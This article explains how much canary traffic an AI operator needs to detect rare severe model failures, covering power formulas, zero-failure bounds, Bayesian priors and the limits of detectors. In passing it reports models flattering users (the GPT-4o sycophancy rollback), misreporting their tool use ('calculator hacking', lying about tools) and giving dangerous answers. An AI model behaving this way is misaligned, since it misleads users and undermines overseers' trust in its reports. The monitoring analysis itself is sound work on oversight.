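# Statistical power of canary releases to detect rare severe model failures

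## What a canary release is and what it measures

In a canary release, the operator of a software service sends a small share of live traffic to a new version, leaves the old version serving everyone else, and compares the two before the new version reaches all users. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners took underground because poisonous gas overcomes a small bird sooner than a person. Large internet companies use canary releases for routine software changes, and companies that run AI models use them for new models and new prompts (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model).

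Canaries work well against faults that affect many users at once. Whether they reveal a rare failure depends on their statistical power, which is the probability that a canary raises an alarm when the new version has the failure. Suppose a chat service handles 10 million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to a new AI model. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a full release would produce about ten dangerous answers a day. The canary handles 100,000 conversations a day, so it would produce one every ten days on average, and most canaries end well before that.

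Canarying means deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it there, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on site reliability engineering. The part that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. Engineers also call the whole trial a canary. The traffic share, f, is the fraction of all traffic that goes to the canary, and a staged rollout raises f in steps to 100%.

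Google traces most of its incidents to new software versions and configuration changes. Tests before release catch some defects, but a test environment never exactly matches the live one, and the tests probably miss some situations that real users create. Without a canary, the remaining defects reach every user at once.

### From deployment to decision

For AI models, the canary usually comes late in a series of checks. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes one such series. Engineers first run the changed model on a fixed set of prompts. Next, they copy live requests to it and record its answers without showing them to users, a step known as shadow traffic. In the canary release that follows, the model serves a small fraction of real requests, and if it stays within agreed limits for a set period, it takes over all of them.

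A canary starts when a rollout tool installs the new version on some of the servers and a router directs the chosen share of traffic to them. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the next steps. The rollout tool sends a central analysis service the list of canary servers, the list of control servers and the period to compare. The service fetches measurements for both groups and runs a series of checks, such as whether the canary's crash rate is significantly greater than the control's. If any check fails, the service returns a verdict of FAIL. Depending on the verdict, the rollout tool continues the rollout, reverses it (a "rollback") or alerts an engineer. The analysis needs at least five minutes of data, and in 2018 Google ran it on hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Kayenta, an open-source tool from Netflix and Google, automates the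 same kind of comparison for other companies.

The verdict depends on whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control. Davidovič and Beyer stress that the service does not try to establish absolute health. A new version can therefore pass with a fault it shares with the old one.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a simpler procedure to customers who run their own machine-learning models. In the example in AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting*, the operator opens 30% of the new version's server capacity to live traffic and waits ten minutes. If a preset alarm goes off in that time, all traffic returns to the old version; otherwise, the rest moves to the new version and a second waiting period begins.

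Ten minutes is short for a canary release. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a typical share of 1% or less, held for a few hours to a day, before the rollout widens to 10%, 50% and 100%. For applications that rely on language models, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends monitoring 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours and rolling back immediately if user satisfaction falls or a smaller share of outputs meets the application's requirements.

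### Why operators split the metrics by version

Google gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of its requests. If it were released to everyone, 20% of all requests would fail. On a canary that receives 5% of requests, it adds only 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, to the overall error rate. The canary exposes far fewer users to the fault, but it also makes the fault harder to detect in the overall error rate, because a 1% error rate may be hard to distinguish from the errors that occur anyway. When the operator plots the two versions separately, the canary shows 20% errors and the control almost none.

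The dilution grows as the canary shrinks and the failure becomes rarer. In the chat service above, a 1% canary with a failure rate of one in a million adds one failure per hundred million conversations to the overall rate.

Some alarms combine data from the old and new servers. Of the two sample alarms in AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*, one averages errors across both groups, and the other measures response time on the new servers alone. AWS warns that errors from the old servers can trip the pooled alarm and end the deployment. The pooled alarm can also miss a bad new version if the healthy old version keeps the average error rate below the threshold.

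The two versions also need to run at the same time. An operator who replaces the old version on Monday and compares the new one with the weekend before will find differences that come from the users, not the release. Google describes a subtler case, in which a canary runs for 30 minutes but the monitoring system counts errors per hour. The comparison then includes errors from before the canary started, which can make a good release fail.

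### Metrics, size and duration

The usual canary metrics come from general monitoring. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four metrics for any service with users: latency (how long a response takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how close the system is to its capacity). Errors are mostly identified by status codes, the numbers a web server attaches to each response. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean a faulty request, and codes in the 500s mean a server fault. Spotify adds crash rates, and advises against using engagement or retention during a canary because the sample is too small to show meaningful differences.

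For its sample web service, Google prefers status codes and latency to processor load, which can rise without harming users. It suggests ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. Operators who receive too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off.

The right size and length for a canary depend on what the operator wants to measure. A handful of requests is too few when users ask for many different things, and a canary run at a quiet hour will miss faults that appear only under heavy load. But a larger canary exposes more people to any defect, and a team that releases every day cannot run a week-long canary if it follows Google's advice to run one at a time. Google's compromise is to start with a small stage judged on the clearest signals, such as crashes and failed requests, and then run a larger one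 for metrics that need more data. Spotify estimates that a canary of 1% or less is large enough to detect a fivefold rise in crashes or a 200-millisecond jump in latency, but too small to detect subtle changes.

Google also has a simple way to estimate how much a bad canary harms a service's reliability. A service has a reliability target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the failures this target allows are its "error budget". A bad canary uses up this budget in proportion to the traffic it receives, so a 5% canary uses a twentieth of what a full release would use over the same period. The estimate assumes the worst case, in which every request to the canary fails. According to a footnote, it covers only availability and leaves out the impact of incidents such as a data leak. This limit matters a great deal for AI models, because a model that answers every request promptly but tells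 one user how to hurt themselves uses none of the error budget.

### False alarms, power and failure rates

Google's chapter deliberately omits statistics but describes the central trade-off, which is that too strict a definition of acceptable behaviour fails good releases and too loose a definition passes bad ones. Statisticians quantify this trade-off with two probabilities. The false alarm rate, α, is the probability that a test flags a new version that is no worse than the old one. Power is the probability that the test flags a new version that is worse in the way that matters.

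With a fixed amount of data, a given test gains power only by accepting more false alarms. Checking more metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a team checks twelve independent metrics, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, and rejects the release if any check fails. A harmless version will then fail with probability 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. To reduce this, the team has to lower the false alarm rate of each check, which makes each check miss more real faults.

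A canary's statistical power depends on how common the failure is. Almost any test has close to 100% power to detect a fault that breaks a fifth of all requests, but the same test may have hardly any power to detect a rare failure, because no metric can register a failure that has not yet happened in the canary's traffic.

The failure rate depends on whether failures are counted per request, per conversation or per user. A request is one message to the service, a conversation contains several requests, and a user may hold many conversations. Suppose a model fails on a single message in one conversation in a million, and the average conversation has ten messages. The failure rate per message is then one in ten million. If each user holds 20 conversations a month, and the failures are spread evenly across users, about one user in 50,000 encounters the failure in a month.

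A rate can be several times higher when counted per user than per message. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. These rates measure signals from users, not model failures, but a failure rate depends on the unit in the same way. The conversation is a natural unit for a chat service. The failure rate, p, is then the probability that one conversation contains the failure, and the exposure, n, is the number of conversations the canary has served.

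### Frequency and severity

A failure rate measures how often something goes wrong, not how much harm it does. For example, two faulty versions of the chat service might each run on a 1% canary. The first makes an extra 2% of conversations time out, and the second gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million.

| | Extra timeouts | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2 in 100 conversations | 1 in 1,000,000 conversations |
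| Expected in the canary, per day | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| Expected after full release, per day | 200,000 | 10 |
| Usual harm to the user | a delay and a second attempt | possibly injury or death |

The timeouts occur more than once a minute, so an ordinary comparison of error rates will find them quickly. They are a nuisance, and a rollback ends them. The dangerous answers are severe failures, meaning failures so harmful that even a few cases matter. But if the operator counted each dangerous answer the same as a timeout, the error rate would rise by only 0.0001 percentage points.

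Automated comparisons also have difficulty with severe failures, which are so rare that their count is normally zero. Davidovič and Beyer report that Google's relative tests, such as whether a metric rose by more than 5%, behave very badly when the metric is normally zero. They add that this had caused little trouble in practice, which is plausible for a system that mostly monitors error ratios and processor use.

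Tests before release can also miss rare, severe failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends targeted tests for these risks, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million.

### What changes when the release is an AI model

Operators canary AI models for much the same reason as other software: offline tests cannot fully predict how a model will behave in use. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists quality, latency and cost as the things a model canary compares. Latency and cost can be measured as they are for ordinary software. Quality is harder to measure because a language model produces open-ended text and a prompt has many acceptable answers. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk on Microsoft's Azure Copilot, Burns (2025)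 observed that a model release is rarely clearly "working" or "broken". A change makes some responses better and others worse, so engineers have to judge it over many inputs.

Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a thousand safe answers and then a harmful one. Engineers can confirm many ordinary software bugs by repeating the input that triggered them, but a failed attempt to reproduce a model's bad answer is weak evidence that the report was wrong.

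The largest difference for a canary is in the status codes. Google distinguishes explicit errors, such as a code of 500, from implicit ones, such as a code of 200 with the wrong content. A harmful answer from a model is normally an implicit error, because the server received a request, generated text and returned it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that even when its safety classifiers stop a response, the refusal arrives with a code of 200, so monitoring error rates alone will miss it. When the model itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text. An operator who wants to count harmful answers therefore needs a separate detector, such as a second model that grades conversations.

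Incidents at Anthropic show that faults in answer quality can take far longer to fix than serving errors. In January 2026 a deployment cut the company's serving capacity and users received errors. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reports that engineers rolled it back and restored normal service within about four hours. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug, shipped on March 26 of that year and fixed on April 10, that made the company's coding assistant lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two other changes had worsened answers for different groups of users on different dates, and at first Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The company has since promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might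 make its models less capable.

A small live test can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first tried the update on a small number of users and judged it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers, completed the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later. Sycophancy was a broad change in the model's behaviour, so the test's small size probably did not hide it. OpenAI said the test lacked the right signals, and more users giving the same kinds of feedback would probably have made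 the update look even better.

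## How much traffic it takes to see a rare failure

A canary's power to detect a rare failure depends mainly on how many conversations it serves. The calculation is simple if we assume that the detector flags every real failure and nothing else, that conversations fail independently of one another, and that the operator halts the rollout after a single failure. These assumptions all overstate the canary's power. Real detectors miss some failures, and real failures cluster among particular users and topics, so an operator will usually need more traffic than the figures below.

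### The chance of at least one failure

If a new version fails in a fraction p of conversations, one conversation passes without the failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The canary's power is the probability that at least one of them fails:

power = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) derives the same formula for programs that control aircraft, with n as the number of inputs the program has processed.

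For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is almost exactly e^(−np), so power depends on the product np, which is the number of failures to expect in the canary. An expectation of one failure gives only 63% power, because about 37% of such canaries contain no failure at all. To reach 95% power, the operator sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A canary must be large enough to contain about three failures on average for the operator to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That takes about 3/p conversations, where p is the probability of failure per conversation. A 50% chance takes about 0.7/p conversations, an 80% chance 1.6/p, and a 99% chance 4.6/p.

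The calendar time follows from the traffic:

days = n / (traffic share × daily traffic)

In the chat service example, the canary serves 100,000 conversations a day. One day of canarying therefore has a power of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%, to detect the one-in-a-million failure. The operator needs 3 million conversations, or 30 days of canarying, for 95% power. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates.

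| Failure rate | Conversations for 95% power | Time at a 1% share | Power after one day | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 1% | 1 |

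A one-day canary catches nearly all failures that happen once in 10,000 conversations but almost none that happen once in 10 million. Many of the failures that AI companies already track are common enough to catch easily. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced several kinds of disallowed content in ChatGPT. The rates ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 answers for self-harm to 110 per 100,000 for sexual content. Even at one answer per conversation, a canary with 100,000 conversations on its first day would probably include a few self-harm cases. The failure in the running example is 37 times rarer than those cases.

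The same formula gives the power of the canary settings described earlier. On the example service, a 5% canary that runs for 24 hours serves 500,000 conversations and has 39% power to detect the one-in-a-million failure. A 10% canary that runs for 48 hours serves 2 million and has 86% power. The AWS example, with 30% of capacity open for ten minutes, would serve about 21,000 conversations and have 2% power.

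These figures depend on the size of the service. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would need more than eight years to reach 95% power with a 1% canary, and 30 days even if it sent all its traffic to the new version. It would also have fewer failures after release, about one every ten days.

A larger traffic share shortens the wait for a rare failure without necessarily harming more people. If the operator halts the release at the first failure, one user has encountered it, whether the canary took 1% of traffic or 50%. At 50%, the operator would reach 3 million conversations in about 14 hours. The added harm from a larger canary comes from more frequent faults, which reach more users, and from the conversations the new version serves before the operator realizes that something has gone wrong.

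The formula also works when some conversations carry more risk than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability pᵢ of producing the bad behaviour, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). When the router picks conversations at random from all traffic, the formula needs only the average risk across that traffic, p. If one conversation in 10,000 has a 1% risk and the rest have none, p is one in a million.

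Independence is a stronger assumption. Conversations that share a user, a retrieved document or a server fault may fail together, and then no failures may occur for a long time. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 responses linked in this way can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

### When one failure is not enough

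Few operators will stop a release over a single flagged conversation, because the detector may have been wrong or the old version may have the same failure. If the type of failure is new, reviewers may also need several examples to recognise a pattern.

Suppose the operator halts the release only after k failures. The number of failures in the canary is binomial, and for rare failures it is approximately Poisson with mean np. The power is then approximately the probability that a Poisson variable with this mean is at least k.

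| Failures needed to halt | Expected failures for 95% power | Days in the running example | Power after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 30 | 95% |
| 2 | 4.7 | 47 | 80% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 63 | 58% |
| 5 | 9.2 | 92 | 18% |
| 10 | 15.7 | 157 | 0.1% |

Waiting for a second failure reduces power proportionally more in short canaries. After one day, the power in the running example falls from 9.5% to 0.5%. In longer canaries, the traffic needed grows more slowly than the number of failures required, because large counts vary less in proportion to their mean. Waiting for ten failures takes about five times as much traffic as waiting for one, but ten users will have encountered the failure by the time the operator acts.

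OpenAI had to choose such a number when it looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Before examining the model's live traffic, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the traffic would contain no new type of misaligned behaviour at or above a certain rate, which they call the detectable-incidence threshold. They planned to sample answers from a two-week window starting seven days after release and search them for types of misaligned behaviour missing from their existing list.

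The threshold follows from four numbers. The sample held about 700,000 answers, and the team assumed its audit would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. The team allowed for up to 10 new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing one or more types at or above the threshold.

The team first divided the 5% among the ten types, which leaves 0.5% for each. The total stays within 5% even if the types are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. The team then looked for the failure rate at which a type has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times in the sample. A Poisson variable with a mean of 20.0 has a 0.5% chance of being below 10, so the threshold is 20 divided by 700,000, or 2.86 in 100,000.

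For a sample of n answers, the same rules give a threshold of about 20/n, compared with 3/n for a single known failure that needs to occur only once. Requiring ten occurrences raises the numerator from 3 to 15.7, and allowing for ten types raises it to 20.

The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic, which is consistent with the prediction. A service that generates 10 million answers a day could still produce up to 286 failures of one type daily without exceeding the threshold. A failure that occurs once in a million answers would appear in the sample 0.7 times on average, and the chance of it appearing ten times is about four in a billion. To lower the threshold to one in a million, OpenAI would have to audit 20 million answers.

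The threshold also refers to answers. At ten answers per conversation, it corresponds to about 29 in 100,000 conversations.

The audit is assumed to find every type with ten occurrences, but the evidence for this is thin. It consists of one earlier case, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A retrospective audit would have found this behaviour before release, but Williams and colleagues note that it was relatively common. An audit could recognise a common, odd behaviour and still miss ten scattered cases of something subtler.

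### What a canary without failures shows

When a canary has finished and the detector has flagged nothing, the operator usually wants to know how high the failure rate could still be, which is the opposite of the problem the power formula solves.

After n conversations without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p instead of n. The approximation is very close. For 13,000 trials, *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the exact bound as 2.9954/13,000.

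Doctors often learn the rule from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero, but only for samples of more than 30.

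In another of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, the standard dye that radiologists inject before a scan causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Of 167 patients given a new dye, none has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new dye's risk, which is twelve times the risk of the old one. The new dye could therefore still be much more dangerous.

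For the chat service, one day without a failure at a 1% share gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 dangerous answers a day at full release. Thirty days without a failure lower the bound to 1 in a million, or ten dangerous answers a day. So after a month, the operator can only just rule out failure rates above the one in the running example.

Less demanding claims need far less traffic. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an operator will accept a customer-support model only if the upper 95% bound on its serious failure rate is below 2.5%. Meeting this requirement takes 119 conversations without a serious failure.

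The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were exactly 3/n, only 5% of canaries of this size would finish without a failure. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. That claim would require an assumption about how plausible each rate was before the canary began.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so operators can overstate the total risk by adding bounds together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when a decision-maker combines several probabilities, each set at its upper limit. Suppose a canary has shown none of ten kinds of severe failure. Adding the ten bounds gives 30/n for the total rate. But the total count is also zero, so the rule of three gives 3/n for all ten together.

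### The Bayesian answer and its prior

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believes about the failure rate before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. For failure rates, the usual prior is a beta distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Using this prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* conversations. After *n* more conversations without a failure, *b* becomes *b* + *n*, and the expected failure rate is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

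A modest prior hardly affects the result when the data contain hundreds of failures, but it can determine the result when they contain none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show this with the 167 patients in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A uniform prior (a = b = 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives an upper bound of 3/168, almost the same as the rule of three. Other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give smaller upper bounds, and the bound approaches zero as a and b both do.

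The paper also includes a calculation with a prior based on the old dye. This prior sets the expected risk at the old dye's 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is less than five times as high. With the same data, 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

The effect is just as large in the chat service. The table shows what different priors imply after the canary has served 100,000 conversations in one day without a failure. The last prior treats 10 million failure-free conversations on the old version as if the new one had served them.

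| Method | Upper 95% bound, per 100,000 | Expected rate, per 100,000 | Expected failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 3.0 | none given | none given |
| Uniform prior (a = 1, b = 1) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 1.9 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Old version's record (a = 1, b = 10 million) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 |

The two supposedly neutral priors give expected rates that differ by a factor of two. Using the old version's record lowers the expected rate a hundredfold, even though the new version has served no more conversations.

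Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should show what they call candour by stating a prior that reflects what they really know and reporting the whole resulting distribution, not a single pessimistic bound. One of their reasons is that a cautious input can make a danger look less likely. One co-author's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that seemingly conservative bound gives Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while the team's own prior gives 5.3%.

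The Bayesian argument works best when the prior rests on evidence that outsiders can check. An operator who wants to ship a release has an incentive to choose a favourable prior, and a canary with no failures provides no evidence against it. Reporting the 3/n bound next to the Bayesian figure lets readers see how much of the reassurance comes from the canary rather than the prior.

The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that a clean record will continue. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should give it a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). The program therefore has only a one-half chance of running for another t₀ without failing.

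The same formula applies to conversations. A 1% canary that runs for 30 days serves as many conversations as the full service handles in 7.2 hours. If the canary finishes without a severe failure and the operator had no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of a severe failure is 50% within the first 7.2 hours after full release and 77% within the first day. Assuming no prior knowledge is pessimistic, because it gives high failure rates as much weight as low ones and ignores every test the model passed before the canary. But an operator who expects a much lower chance of failure is relying on those earlier tests.

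### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone canaried AI models. Critical aircraft systems must often have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life.

Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system meant to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

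Each remaining fault takes longer to find as earlier ones are fixed, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also cite a study of large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

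*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. In the United States, 1.09 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

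Estimating the death rate takes more driving than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer who wanted to know the rate to within 20% would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The chat service would need 96 million conversations for the same precision, which a 1% canary would take more than two and a half years to serve.

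The times depend heavily on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, a contributor asked why the calculation assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. The objection is fair, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what tests could establish before release, and a developer with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released the product.

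Driverless cars have since covered distances close to those in the RAND report. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 94% fewer than the roughly 50 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That difference is too large to be chance.

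Waymo's cars had not yet driven the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require for deaths alone, and the company's data hub counts deaths only together with serious injuries. At the reported rate of more than 4 million miles a week, the cars would have passed 275 million miles around the middle of 2026. That would meet the RAND standard only if none of those miles had involved a death. The same miles can therefore provide strong evidence about serious crashes but much weaker evidence about fatal ones, just as a canary can provide strong evidence about timeouts but much weaker evidence about dangerous answers.

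A large chat service can measure rare failures more easily than an aircraft maker can because it runs many conversations in parallel. At full traffic, the example service reaches 3 million conversations in 7.2 hours. A failure rate of one in a million is therefore easy to measure after release, but the measurement depends on users encountering the failure, and about three will in that time.

Butler and Finelli identified one way to shorten the test, which is to run the system much faster in testing than in operation. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes 1.3 years. They thought this was of little use for flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second, and pointed out that checking an output can take longer than producing it. Replaying past conversations to a model before release shortens testing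 in the same way, but the work of grading the answers limits how much.

Another response is to design the system so that no single part has to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which safety-critical software is never assumed to fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it has to act. The plant also relies on separate safety mechanisms. A chat service could combine a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations with a filter that misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the two failed independently, a dangerous answer would reach the user in one conversation in a million. The operator could test the model's rate of dangerous answers within a day.

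The weak point is the assumption that the model and the filter fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Running the versions together improved reliability, but much less than independence would predict, because some inputs were hard for every version. Similarly, an unusually phrased request that misleads the model may also mislead the filter. To find out how often both fail, the operator still has to count events that occur once in a million conversations.

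### How far earlier versions count as evidence

An operator usually has some evidence about a new version before the canary begins. The old version may have served hundreds of millions of conversations, and the new one may differ from it only slightly. If the old version's record applied fully to the new one, a short canary would be enough.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that putting an old system's data directly into Bayes' theorem makes the analyst too certain about the new system. The more data the old system had, the more slowly the estimate moves towards the new system's true failure rate.

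In the chat service example, suppose the operator again counts 10 million failure-free conversations from the old version, but the new version fails once in 100,000 conversations. After ten days, the canary has served a million conversations, with about ten failures. The canary's data alone give a rate of about 10 per million, but the pooled estimate is still only about 1 per million, which is ten times too low.

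*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* recommends asking experts how much they expect the failure rate to change, and building that change into the model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured such changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for 20 categories of behaviour. In 13 of them, the rate changed by less than a factor of two. But the rate at which the model lied about its use of tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 answers, and the rate of calculator hacking rose from 11 to 35. For many common failures, then, the old rate is a reasonable first guess. Assuming no change predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well overall as the team's own simulation did.

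There is less data on rare failures. In the same study, the rate of extremist content per 100,000 answers was 0.1 in GPT-5, 2.0 in GPT-5.1, 0.8 in GPT-5.2 and 4.6 in GPT-5.4. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across the four versions, so the GPT-5 figure is probably based on a single case, and the apparent twentyfold rise to GPT-5.1 is very uncertain. Samples of this size cannot show whether a failure that occurs once in a million conversations has a stable rate across versions. Data from an old version also cannot reveal a failure that the new version introduces, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

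A good record of past releases is only modest evidence about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini treat each of a developer's products as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n successes in n trials, an observer with no prior knowledge should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company has released nine models without a severe failure, the tenth has a 10/11 chance of success and a 9% chance of a severe failure. They consider even this estimate optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

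A minor software edit can introduce a serious fault, even when the edit is a repair. Its effects are harder to predict than those of strengthening one part of a bridge, which an engineer can usually calculate. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a fix, only a long period without failures can show that the fix introduced nothing worse. An operator who halts a canary, rewrites the prompt and resumes should therefore restart the count of failure-free traffic.

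The count should restart for other changes too. According to Zhao, a reliability claim about a language model covers one configuration, which includes the model's weights, standing instructions, random sampling settings, retrieved documents, surrounding filters and request routing. A change to any of these can make earlier evidence less relevant, which limits how much evidence a canary can accumulate in practice. If the example service changes its standing instructions every week, a 1% canary collects at most 700,000 conversations on any one configuration, enough for 50% power to detect the one-in-a-million failure.

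## Recognising a severe failure in the logs

The traffic figures so far are correct only if the operator notices every severe failure in the canary and never mistakes a safe conversation for one. Every detector misses some failures, and most also flag safe conversations. When a failure occurs once in a million conversations, false flags can outnumber real ones by a thousand to one.

### What each detector catches

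| Detector | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error codes | crashes, timeouts, empty responses | harmful text that the server delivers normally |
| Keyword rules | known phrases and patterns | paraphrases, and harm that depends on context |
| Model used as grader | harm that shows only in the meaning of an answer | failures that its instructions do not cover |
| Human reviewers | subtle harm and new kinds of failure | whatever they have no time to read |
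| User reports | harm that users notice and mind | harm that users do not notice or cannot report |

A check for errors alone can miss almost every defect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations to test an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The release gate, an automatic check that can block a new version, failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

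A model also graded the conversations and often detected the problem. In a set of 220, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate did not use the notes and passed all 220. The grading form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so the model filed 113 of its 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts under "brand voice". A canary's sensitivity should be measured across the whole chain from the conversation to the decision to halt.

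Keyword rules can catch faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, but they miss dangers that depend on how messages relate to each other. In one scenario, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation contains no suspicious words, so a detector has to compare it with the allergy and the cart.

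Model graders can follow such a conversation, but they mistake some harmless answers for harmful ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored worse than its predecessor on hateful content. The lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

Human reviewers disagree too. OpenAI had clinicians judge ChatGPT's responses to users in distress, and they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. If their errors are independent, and they are as likely to pass a bad response as to fail a good one, each is right about 82–87% of the time. They would probably agree more often on clear-cut failures.

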